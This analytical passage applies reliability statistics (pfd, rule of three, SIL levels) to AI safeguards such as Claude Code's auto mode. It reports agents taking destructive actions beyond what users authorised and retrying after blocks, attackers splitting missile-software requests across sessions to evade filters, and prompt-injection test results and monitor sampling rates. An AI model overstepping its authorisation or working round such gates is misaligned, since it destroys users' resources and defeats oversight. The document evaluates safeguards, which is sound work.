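Reliability models usually treat demands as independent events that arrive at a steady average rate. Jin and colleagues consider this assumption adequate when demands show no particular trend. Attacks on an AI filter may be much less regular. If somebody publishes a way to bypass the filter, hundreds of people may try it within a few days.

Suppose the 50 malware demands a year are an average, and the demands actually come in bursts of 500 about once every ten years. If the pfd stays at 1% during a burst, the expected number of harmful passes is still 0.5 a year. But the chance of at least one harmful pass in a year falls from about 39% with a steady stream to about 10% with bursts, and a year with a burst has five harmful passes on average. If the attackers all reuse one working method, most of the 500 demands could get through.

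Bursts also make the demand rate hard to estimate. At a steady rate of 50 demands a year, the probability of three months without any is about four in a million. With bursts, an operator could easily go five years without a demand and conclude that the hazard had almost disappeared. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that the failure rate of software over time depends on the pattern of demands as well as on pfd. The pfd can also change with the demand rate, since human reviewers may miss more when threats are rare.

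### What to report for each hazard

An operator should report pfd separately for each hazard, with the demand rate beside it. PFH suits outages when demands are frequent, because losing the filter then leads to harm almost at once. It does not suit wrong decisions, because their number depends on the number of demands.

| Hazard | Main figure to report | What the operator must know |
|---|---|---|
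| Rare and grave, such as weapons help | pfd, including time when the safeguard is off | Results on realistic test cases, outage history, and a plausible range for the demand rate |
| Occasional, such as malware | Expected harmful passes a year | The number of demands, including missed ones, and how they cluster |
| Constant, such as scam messages | Expected harmful passes a day, with outages listed separately | pfd on current traffic, average and peak demand rates, and how quickly staff notice an outage |

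For a rare hazard, the demand rate may be little more than a guess. If demands for weapons help could come between once in 50 years and twice a year, the filter with a 1% pfd would let one through between once in 5,000 years and once in 50 years. The operator should give the whole range, because a single figure would hide how much of the uncertainty comes from the demand rate.

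## How much does a record without failures prove?

For a rare and grave hazard, an operator may have recorded only a few demands and no known misses. The pfd could still be well above zero, since a safeguard that misses one demand in 100 will usually stop all of the first ten. A clean record gives an upper bound on the pfd, which depends on how many demands the safeguard has faced.

### The rule of three

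Suppose a safeguard with a pfd of p faces n independent demands. It stops each one with probability 1 − p, so it stops all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = α, where α = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln α. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

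p ≈ −ln α / n ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and the 3 becomes 4.6.

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 uses the same calculation to work out how much failure-free operation engineers need. Ladkin and Littlewood explain that to claim a probability of failure on demand below 10^−x, engineers need 3 × 10^x demands without failure for 95% confidence, or 4.6 × 10^x for 99%.

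| Claim | Upper limit of | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| pfd below 10% | SIL 1 | 30 | 46 |
| pfd below 1% | SIL 2 | 300 | 460 |
| pfd below 0.1% | SIL 3 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| pfd below 0.01% | SIL 4 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

Only demands count towards these totals, not harmless requests.

Ladkin and Littlewood describe 95% confidence as a 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its limit. That interpretation requires a prior, and it works if the assessor initially treats every probability of failure on demand (pfd) from 0 to 100% as equally likely. This is pessimistic for a carefully designed safeguard. An assessor who can justify a more favourable prior needs fewer failure-free demands to reach the same confidence.

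### The cost of a single failure

If the safeguard misses one demand, the tester has to allow for two ways of getting a result that good, no misses or exactly one:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = α

To support a claim that the failure rate is no more than 0.1% at 95% confidence, a test needs about 3,000 demands if there are no misses, about 4,740 if there is one, and about 6,300 if there are two. The labelling of one doubtful case can therefore matter a great deal, since calling it a miss in an otherwise clean record adds about 1,740 demands to the test.

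The tester also has to decide in advance how many misses to allow. Suppose the plan is to stop at 3,000 demands if there are no misses, and to carry on to 4,740 if there is one. A safeguard with a pfd of exactly 0.1% then has two chances to pass. It passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, so the real confidence is about 92% instead of 95%.

A safeguard that meets the target can easily fail the test. If its true pfd is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 demands without a miss. At 0.01%, the chance is only 74%. A developer who expects to pass on the first attempt needs either a safeguard with a true pfd at least ten times below the limit or a longer test that allows some misses.

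### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much this kind of evidence could prove. Civil aircraft, for example, were required to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure from one system over 30 years. By the rule of three, supporting that requirement would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

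Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, came to the same conclusion at NASA in the same year. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

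Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because frequent faults show up first and rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a military-style command and control system. After the 40th failure, testing had taken 22 times as long as the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after the 130th, 70 times as long. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program whose failure probability fell from 98% to 0.08% per input as programmers removed six bugs. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

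Nobody requires an AI filter to reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, and a filter is also easier to test than flight software. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in service but can process them quickly in a test. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, their 1.14 million years of testing shrink to 16 days. A filter against weapons requests is such a system. If each test takes a second, testing it on 30,000 dangerous requests takes just over eight hours.

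Finding 30,000 suitable requests is difficult. Butler and Finelli point out that somebody also has to decide whether each output is correct, which can take far longer than producing it. If an expert needs ten minutes to write a realistic request and check the result, 30,000 requests take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Three hundred take 50 hours. Many developers could therefore test enough to support a claim of 1%, but 0.1% would be a serious project, and most would probably not attempt 0.01%.

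Waiting for real demands is much slower. The hypothetical service that receives 50 malware demands a year would need six years without a miss to support a claim that its pfd is below 1%. It receives a real weapons demand only once every five years, so it would need 150 years without a miss to support a claim of even 10% for those.

These totals matter only for safeguards that rarely fail. A gate that misses 17% of demands, as auto mode did in Anthropic's March 2026 figures, will on average miss one of the first six.

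### When the rule of three holds

Ladkin and Littlewood require a complete record of failures, an unchanged distribution of demands, and independent demands that each have the same probability of failure. AI safeguards can easily violate all of these conditions.

Demands are not independent when they are variations on one another. An attacker who finds a promising wording will try many versions of it. When Claude Code blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, so the agent's next attempt may be a variation on the last. A hundred such variations may provide little more information than a single attempt.

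The probability of failure may also drift. Ladkin and Littlewood want the software to start each demand from the same state, because anything left over from earlier work could change its behaviour. Auto mode's classifier reads the user's earlier messages and the agent's earlier tool calls, so its verdict on the same command can differ between sessions. One answer is to treat everything the classifier reads as a single input. Ladkin tries this for an operating system in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015), treating everything between start-up and shutdown as one input. An input that long will almost certainly never recur, and Ladkin concludes that establishing the system's reliability this way is close to infeasible.

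That seems too strict if the only objection is that the same inputs will not come back. A pollster can estimate the whole vote from 1,000 voters without questioning them again, if they are a random sample. For an AI gate, it is harder to tell whether last year's sessions are a fair sample of next year's.

Randomness in the model's answers is not a problem by itself. If the classifier stops a certain command in nine runs out of ten, the one miss in ten becomes part of the pfd. A new version of the classifier, however, may have a different pfd.

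A normal log also leaves out misses. Suppose people eventually notice one miss in five, and every miss is equally likely to be noticed. A record with no known misses then gives an upper bound of about 15/n instead of 3/n. Without some estimate of the share of misses that people notice, the record gives no bound.

### Exactly the same distribution

Ladkin and Littlewood insist on taking "identical" literally. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode in which it routinely fails at its critical task. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. Ordinary users never enter it, so the supplier's records don't cover it. If the combination occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will occasionally fail there, even though the inputs otherwise match the old ones.

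For an AI filter, a new kind of attack could have the same effect as the maintenance mode. Suppose a filter has stopped 3,000 demands without a miss, so the upper bound is 0.1%. If 2% of next year's demands are of a new kind that it always misses, its pfd will be at least 2%, twenty times the bound.

Engineers disagree about which input distributions the Annex D figures cover. *Effects of Non‐Uniform Software Input Sampling on Confidence Levels*, from the functional safety consultancy exida, uses simulations to argue that the figures hold only if testers sample all inputs with equal probability. Ladkin (2015), in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, argues against the same claim using an urn of balls. Each ball represents one run of the program and is labeled with its input, so common inputs appear on many balls. A ball is black if the run failed and white if it succeeded. Drawing balls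 at random and replacing each one gives information about the share of black balls, whatever the labels are.

Ladkin's argument seems right as long as the claim is about the urn that was sampled. exida's worry applies when a tester samples from one mix of inputs and makes a claim about another. Giving every possible input an equal chance of being sampled would not help in testing an AI filter, because nearly all possible strings of text are gibberish. A useful sample resembles the demands the filter will meet in use.

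### Nine misses in 52

Auto mode's 17% miss rate on real overeager actions is about nine misses in 52. If those actions were a random sample of demands, the 95% interval for the pfd would be roughly 8% to 30%. The bottom of that interval is just inside SIL 1, which has an upper limit of 10%. A gate with a pfd of 10% would miss nine or more of 52 demands about 7% of the time, so SIL 1 looks unlikely but is not ruled out.

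Even a perfect score would have proved little. If the gate had stopped all 52 actions, the upper bound would have been 5.6%.

The fast filter's published miss rate of 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of misses in 52 actions, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic's article does not explain the figure, which may be an average over several runs of the filter. Averaging would reduce the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but the result would still be based on only 52 different actions.

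The interval also accounts only for random sampling error. No formula based on n can correct for how Anthropic's staff selected the 52 actions, which left out any action nobody had noticed.

### No successes in 720 attempts

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of auto mode against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, built 72 scenarios and ran each ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have led to something irreversible, such as the theft of sensitive data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode.

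If all 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.42% on the attack success rate. But ten runs of one scenario are hardly independent, since a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If each scenario counts only once, n is 72 and the bound is about 4%.

The truth probably lies somewhere between the two. Survey statisticians use a correlation ρ to describe how alike the repeats are, from 0 for fully independent to 1 for exact copies. With ten repeats of each scenario, the effective number of attempts is

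720 / (1 + 9ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the attempts are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.3%. The test cannot provide an estimate of ρ because every attempt had the same result. For a claim about new attacks, the cautious choice is to count scenarios rather than attempts.

These bounds apply to the agent and its safeguards together. To learn about the gate alone, we need to know how many attacks would have succeeded without it. The testers also ran Claude models in a mode that skips permission checks, and only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average. If the three models each faced all 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160. In nearly every other case the agent ignored the planted instructions, so the gate would have had nothing dangerous to stop.

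A gate that did nothing would therefore have had about a 14% chance of the same clean result across the three models, and about a 50% chance for any one of them. If auto mode did stop two real demands, the upper bound on its pfd is 78%. Anthropic presents the test as evidence that auto mode reduces the risk from prompt injection, but it is much better evidence that these attacks seldom succeed against the models themselves. The testers had tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

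The same test provides more information about a competing safeguard. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a mode called Auto-review that checks actions in a similar way. The testers ran Auto-review with the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | Attacks that succeeded without the gate | Attacks that succeeded with it | Share of demands the gate missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models, auto mode | 0.09% on average | 0% | Anywhere from 0% to 78% |
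| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Auto-review | 19.03% | 5.83% | About 31% |

At 720 attempts, 19.03% is 137 successes and 5.83% is 42, so Auto-review seems to have let through about three in ten of the attacks that needed stopping. The estimate is rough because it compares separate runs and the scenarios repeat. The comparison also comes from a competitor, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review. Even so, Auto-review faced over a hundred real demands, so an assessor can learn more about its pfd from its record of failures than about auto mode's pfd from a clean record.

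### A miss rate of 81%

The first independent study of auto mode gave a far worse figure than Anthropic's. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old branches, cancelling stale computing jobs, restarting unhealthy services and clearing stored files. They varied how precisely the user named the target, how many items the request could cover, and how much damage a mistake could do. Items the user had authorised sat next to very similar ones the agent was supposed to leave alone.

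The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and the gate allowed 115 of them, a miss rate of 81.0%. The 95% interval runs from 73.8% to 87.4%. Ji and colleagues calculated it by resampling whole requests instead of single actions, so that several actions from one session did not count as independent evidence.

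Two different weaknesses contributed to the 81%. In 51 of the 142 cases the agent edited a file inside the project folder, and auto mode allows such edits without consulting the classifier. The classifier saw the other 91 and missed 64, or 70.3%. The formula for a safeguard that is sometimes off works here too, with U as the share of demands that bypass the classifier:

0.359 + 0.641 × 0.703 = 0.81

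The file edits are the less convincing part. In the test environment, files in the project folder listed the jobs, services and stored objects, and the agent edited the list when it could not find the usual command. On a real storage service, deleting a line from a local file would often leave the stored object untouched. Ji and colleagues reply that some real projects do keep their operating state in such files, for example when engineers describe a whole computer network in code. But even without the file edits, the classifier missed most of the unsafe actions that reached it.

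The labels seem sound enough to support that conclusion. A fixed rule used the ticket number, owner and environment to determine which items each request authorised. Another model, Claude Opus, then judged every action against the rule. One person checked 50 of its judgements and agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues found that reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. This understates the possible effect of labelling errors a little, because the same rate of disagreement across all 253 actions would affect about 30 labels. If all 30 were harmless actions wrongly counted as misses, the rate would still be about 76%.

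The study is limited to one agent model, with one run per request, on artificial tasks in April 2026. The result also depends on the mix of tasks. The gate missed 93% of unsafe actions when the agent was clearing out stored files but 53% when it was cancelling jobs, and clearing out files accounted for 84 of the 142 unsafe actions.

Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the two sets of cases are so different. They wrongly call the 17% a rate on production traffic, when it comes from the 52 selected actions. But their explanation is right, and the other published figures for auto mode also vary widely.

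| Dangerous cases | When published | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data | March 2026 | 5.7% |
| 52 real overeager actions | March 2026 | 17% |
| 142 unsafe actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | April 2026 | 81% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety testing company, after Anthropic had strengthened the gate | August 2026 | 7% |

Anthropic changed the gate between the first and last figures, which accounts for some of the spread. But the two March figures are for the same gate and still differ by a factor of three.

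If nine in ten of a company's demands resemble the 52 overeager actions and one in ten resembles the ambiguous tasks, its overall pfd is about 23%. Suppose an improved gate stopped 3,000 demands like the 52 without a miss but did no better than before on the ambiguous tasks. That record would support a pfd below 0.1% for demands like the 52, but the company's overall pfd would still be about 8%.

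## Why is a count of blocked requests not a count of hazardous demands?

The rule of three requires the number of demands a safeguard has faced, but an operator's log contains the number of blocks. Suppose a company's agents send a gate 1,000,000 actions, 100 of which are dangerous. The gate blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones, as auto mode did in Anthropic's March 2026 tests.

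| | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 83 | 17 |
| Harmless | about 4,000 | about 995,900 |

The log contains about 4,083 blocks, but only 83 of them (2%) stopped a dangerous request. The gate also missed 17 dangerous requests, which the log doesn't record. An analyst who treats every block as a hazardous demand, and who knows of no misses, would count 4,083 demands without a failure. By the rule of three, the pfd would then be below about 0.07%, which is within SIL 3. In fact the gate missed 17 of the 100 dangerous requests, so the true pfd is 17%, too high even for SIL 1.

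The analyst would reach almost the same answer for a gate that could not recognise danger at all. If a gate blocked 0.4% of actions at random, it would log 4,000 blocks and the bound would be 0.075%, although its pfd would be 99.6%. False blocks also lower the bound. Working alone, auto mode's fast filter would block about 85,000 harmless actions, and the analyst would then claim a pfd below 0.004%, which is SIL 4, even though the filter's published miss rate was 6.6%.

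Leaving out the false blocks only partly solves the problem. With 83 demands and no known misses, the bound would be about 3.5%. This is still far too low because it omits the 17 misses, which can only be found using evidence outside the list of blocks.

### What fills a block count

Safeguards block some harmless requests too. Anthropic reports that about 10% of auto mode sessions at the company Gusto included a block, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work". But if auto mode's gate wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless tool calls, a session with 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one block. Unless Gusto's sessions are much shorter than that, the gate could produce the same figure even if no session contained a dangerous action.

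Retries also raise the count. An agent that keeps pursuing a forbidden goal in auto mode can be blocked 20 times before the decision returns to a human, so the 83 correct blocks in the example could come from as few as five sessions. A script can retry for much longer, adding 1,440 blocks a day if it resends a refused request once a minute.

Testers can account for most of the requests that a safeguard flags. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons accidentally did not run for eleven months on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors rate and test its models. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff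 read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had potential for both good and harm. The 1,197 transcripts may therefore contain no hazardous demands. Testers probably account for a smaller share of flags on a public service, since many of these contractors were there to test the model.

People also ask about dangerous subjects out of curiosity. Anthropic built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons that caught 94.8% of the dangerous cases in synthetic tests, with no false positives. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about those events, according to Briefly's *Anthropic scanning Claude chats for DIY nuke queries*.

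Finally, a block can be correct under the operator's rules without preventing any harm. Someone who asks how to make a nerve agent may have no intention of making it, or no laboratory. An operator can rarely tell, so for a grave hazard it seems sensible to count any request whose full answer would help a capable attacker as a hazardous demand. But including harmless people in the count can lower the pfd. If 900 curious people ask directly and the filter stops them all, while 100 serious attackers disguise their requests and 17 get through, the pfd is 1.7% overall but 17% for the serious attackers. The operator should report the second figure, because the harm comes from the serious attackers.

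### Attempts, attackers and campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group hid the purpose of the software and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed it. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. A count of requests would include many correct blocks and some misses, even though the whole campaign was a single hazardous demand, which the safeguards missed.

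The choice of unit can greatly change the probability of failure on demand (pfd). Suppose ten attackers work in pairs, making five campaigns. Each attacker sends a filter ten dangerous requests, and 17 of the 100 get through.

| Unit | Misses spread across all ten attackers | All misses went to two attackers in different campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 17 of 100 (17%) | 17 of 100 (17%) |
| Attacker | 10 of 10 (100%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
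| Campaign | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

If every request has an independent 17% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about an 84% chance of at least one success. Persistence can also make a filter look better than it is. An attacker who fails 99 times and then succeeds adds 99 blocks and one miss to the count of requests.

The best unit depends on how the harm happens. When an agent deletes files, each command does its own damage, so an operator can count commands. If one complete answer would be enough to hurt people, counting attackers makes more sense, since the first success matters far more than the second. Missile software falls between the two, because the group needed many answers and each block may have slowed it down. For a project like that, an assessor has to decide how much help counts as a miss.

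The demand rate must use whichever unit the operator chooses. In the first column of the table, multiplying ten attackers a month by 17% would predict 1.7 successful attackers a month, but all ten succeeded.

Counting attackers is also harder than counting requests. A Russia-based group that built software for armed drones used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. In another case, somebody used Claude to buy goods for Russian defence customers through intermediaries, and Anthropic notes that each request looked mundane on its own. A safeguard that checks requests one at a time might record no challenge in such a campaign. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they cannot show how common such campaigns are.

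### What would have happened without the block

When a safeguard blocks a request, no one can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the block alone doesn't show whether it was needed. Salako and Muhammad distinguish two ways of judging the self-driving monitor's decisions. The analyst either checks an allowed manoeuvre against what happened next, which they call factual adjudication, or reconstructs what would have happened without an intervention, which they call counterfactual adjudication. In both, the analyst ignores the monitor's own score and applies a rule fixed in advance, such as that the planned manoeuvre must not break a stated safety condition.

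They give two examples of reconstruction. Some researchers recorded simulated runs and replayed them with the monitor switched on. Others calculated the path a car on a public road would have taken, sometimes allowing for other drivers' reactions.

Small differences in the reconstruction may decide the label. Salako and Muhammad's invented log includes two interventions in a row. In the first, the car is 23.1 metres from an object and closing at 7.5 metres a second. In the second, it is 22.4 metres away and closing at 7.3 metres a second. At those speeds, contact is about 3.1 seconds away in both cases, but the first intervention is labelled correct and the second a false alarm. A real analyst would have more data than these readings.

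Some blocked actions are easier to judge as hazardous than others. Anthropic credits auto mode with stopping Claude from killing processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. Deletions queued in the same session would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors, so damage was almost certain. In another incident, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. That would have caused harm only if somebody later misused the role or made a mistake with it.

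When a filter blocks a request for dangerous information, two questions remain open: what the model would have answered, and what the person would have done with the answer. An operator can investigate the first question by generating the answer in a closed environment and asking an expert to assess it. In the contractor case, the filters were off, so the transcripts already contained the model's replies, but staff still had to judge whether anyone was likely to misuse them.

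Even a careful reviewer can distort the estimated pfd, because false blocks are so numerous. At the gate with 4,083 blocks, the estimate is 17% if all 17 misses have been found and every block is labelled correctly. If a reviewer recognises all 83 correct blocks but mistakes 1% of the 4,000 false blocks for correct ones, 40 harmless requests are counted as demands and the estimate falls to 12%. If the reviewer mistakes 5% of them, it falls to 5.7%. Salako and Muhammad assume that the labels are right, and their calculations don't include uncertainty about them.

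### When the log does not say which kind of error occurred

Even a log with accurate labels can leave out needed information. Some logs record only that a classifier was wrong, without recording whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm.

Suppose an assessor thinks a monitor is equally likely to be one of two types. The good type is wrong in 1% of cases, almost always through false alarms, and misses a danger in 0.001% of cases. The bad type is wrong in 2% of cases, and half of its errors are misses. The log shows one error in 100 cases. That alone should make the assessor about 58% confident that the monitor is the good type. If the log also shows that the error was a miss, confidence should drop to about 0.3%, because the good type almost never makes that error.

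Salako and Muhammad show how large this effect can be under conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs. Their assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor makes at most about one error in nine billion classifications, counting both misses and false alarms. The monitor runs without an error until the assessor is 95% confident in some upper bound on its error rate, and then it makes one error. The table shows how many further classifications without an error would restore that confidence if the first error comes after about 9 × 10¹¹ classifications.

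| What the log says about the error | What the assessor believed beforehand | Further error-free classifications needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it happened | Either of the beliefs below | About 10¹⁰ |
| Whether it was a miss or a false alarm | Neither kind of error can be rarer than some very small rate | About 10¹³ |
| Whether it was a miss or a false alarm | The total error rate cannot be below some very small rate | No finite number is enough |

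The assessor with the less detailed log needs about a thousand times less evidence than the one in the second row, even though both use the most cautious prior available to them. That prior does not protect the first assessor, because it is cautious only about the information included in the calculation. In the third row, the assessor's beliefs allow that a good monitor may never make one of the two kinds of error. A single error of that kind then rules out a good monitor, and no later run of successes can reverse that conclusion.

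The third result depends on an extreme prior that few people would hold. Salako and Muhammad reply that the assessor's stated beliefs do not rule it out, and that better evidence about each kind of error would rule it out. The numbers suit vehicles, not AI filters, since a service with ten million requests a day would need almost 250 years to reach 9 × 10¹¹ requests. The extra detail makes no difference when no errors occur.

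If a log doesn't record whether each error was a miss or a false alarm, the assessor can repeat the calculation for every possible split of the errors and keep the lowest confidence. With two errors, that means trying two misses, one of each, and two false alarms.

### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

Suppose the number of blocks doubles from one month to the next. The gate from the opening example shows how little that reveals.

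| Change | Blocks in the log | Misses | pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,083 | 17 | 17% |
| Dangerous actions rise from 100 to 5,000 in the same million | 8,130 | 850 | 17% |
| A stricter threshold blocks 0.8% of harmless actions and misses 12% of dangerous ones | 8,087 | 12 | 12% |
| Harmless traffic doubles | 8,082 | 17 | 17% |
| A better classifier stops every dangerous action, with the same rate of false blocks | 4,100 | 0 | 0% |

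The log looks much the same in the three middle rows, although misses range from 12 to 850. Dangerous actions must rise fiftyfold to double the count of blocks, so an operator could easily overlook a fivefold rise. A perfect classifier adds only 17 blocks. If the better classifier also halved the false blocks, the count would fall to about 2,100, and anyone judging the gate by that count would think it had become worse.

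A better detector noticeably raises the count when most detections are correct. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that collects reports of child sexual abuse material (Anthropic, 2026). Of these, 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for previously unknown images. Matching uploads against the digital fingerprints of known images could not have found that material.

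Changes in reporting can have the same effect as changes in detection. NCMEC received more than 3,000 reports of sadistic online exploitation in 2025, over 125% more than the year before, and attributes most of the rise to better reporting by companies.

### What published counts measure

AI developers publish more figures about bans and reports than about blocked requests. Anthropic's best-known series counts banned accounts.

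| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 2.9% | 3.3% | 10.6% |

An almost eightfold rise in bans between the last two periods does not mean that eight times as many people tried to do harm, because one person can open many accounts and the grounds for a ban have widened. Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy, but Anthropic (2026) also lists its commercial and consumer terms and its rules on which countries may use Claude. The higher success rate of appeals might mean that bans became less accurate, or that a different group of people appealed. That rate is not the error rate for all bans, since fewer than 4% of the bans in 2026 led to an appeal.

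OpenAI's reports to NCMEC show that the size of an increase can depend heavily on what is counted. In the first half of 2024, the company sent 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). In the first half of 2025, it sent 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces. The number of reports rose 79-fold, while the number of pieces rose 23-fold. OpenAI explains that several reports may concern one user or one image, and one report may cover several images. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports and 126,226 pieces for the first half of 2026, but neither figure is the number of offenders.

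Older platforms have the same problem on a larger scale. Google's *Ads Safety Report* counts more than 602 million scam-related advertisements removed in 2025 but only about four million accounts suspended for scams, or about 150 removals for every suspension. Xbox found violations in 2.5% of the 14.8 billion pieces of content it moderated that year, but it had also extended its AI detection to 11 more harmful topics (GamesBeat, *Xbox parsed 14.8B pieces of content, according to 2025 Transparency Report*, 2026). A comparison with the previous year would therefore mix changes in user behaviour with changes in what Xbox looked for.

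Some counts also depend on how much traffic is checked. The blog ai.rud.is (2026) summarises how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its models. One monitor checks 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. If the sampling is random, one dangerous event found in the first group represents about four, and one in the second represents about 500. After a further stage removes false positives, about 50 cases a week reach human reviewers. Changing the sampling rates would change that number even if the models behaved the same.

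An operator could make its count far more informative by reviewing a random sample of blocks. For the gate with 4,083 blocks, a sample of 400 would contain about eight correct ones. The 95% interval would run from roughly 1% to 4%, or about 35 to 160 correct blocks in the whole log. This estimate is imprecise, but it would show that few of the 4,083 blocks were hazardous demands. The operator would also need to publish the number of distinct users behind the blocks and the date of every change to the threshold, the classifier or the rules.

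## What do planted threats show about a screening gate?

Planted threats are harmless imitations of dangerous cases that a tester inserts into ordinary traffic without warning. The tester knows how many there are and records which ones the gate stops. Every planted threat that gets through is a miss, and nobody has to work out afterwards whether the case was truly dangerous.

An operator can learn little about the gate's pfd from its log of 4,083 blocks, but a tester can estimate it by planting dangerous actions. If the tester plants 300 and 51 get through, the estimated pfd is 17%, with a 95% interval from about 13% to 22%. The test doesn't measure the demand rate, so the operator still has to find that elsewhere. The operator also has to remove the 249 blocked test actions from the log before counting real blocks.

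The estimate applies to real demands only if the gate treats planted threats as it would treat real ones. American airport security, where auditors have examined the tests as well as the screeners, shows that this is hard to arrange.

### Sixty-seven misses in 70

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers and bags at about 440 American airports. In 2015, undercover testers from its parent department, Homeland Security, tried to get weapons and explosives past its checkpoints. Screeners missed the items in 67 of 70 attempts, according to Fortune (2015).

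The official results are classified, so the figure comes from unnamed officials. ABC News, which broke the story, attributed it to officials briefed on the results, as quoted in Schneier (2015), *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints*. Government officials then confirmed it to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. The department's inspector general, John Roth, gave Congress no number that November. Roth (2015), in *TSA*, described the results as "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across every airport. He said the tests took place at eight airports, whereas the press had reported dozens.

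If the count is right, the observed miss rate is 96%, with a 95% interval from about 88% to 99%. That calculation treats the 70 attempts as independent. Attempts at the same airport share staff and equipment, which could widen the interval, but the consistency Roth reported suggests that the airport made little difference. Seventy attempts are enough to show that a gate is very bad but too few to show that one is very good, since even 70 attempts without a miss would only put the pfd below about 4%.

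The 96% also applies to only one kind of challenge. The testers hid inoperable handguns and simulated explosives on their bodies, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The psychology paper *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives 95% as a miss rate for baggage screeners. That figure seems to come from the same news story, but these tests did not involve finding weapons in bags.

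Roth stressed that the auditors tested the checkpoint as a whole. They found failures in technology, procedures and human judgement, and some layers of security were "simply missing". Fortune describes one attempt in which a tester set off a metal detector, but the officer who then patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. A test of the detector alone would have counted the alarm as a success. In the earlier formula, a planted threat that takes the same route as a real one measures U, the share of time a safeguard is off, together with m, its chance of a miss when it is on.

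The testers' skill affects how far the result applies to real attackers. In 2013, the head of TSA called its red-team testers "super terrorists" who knew exactly what the checkpoint procedures were, according to Good Morning America. If the 2015 testers had known that much, ordinary attackers might have been caught much more often. But Roth said they were auditors without any special knowledge or training. Schneier, a security expert who had often argued that checkpoints do not need to catch everything, called the result bad.

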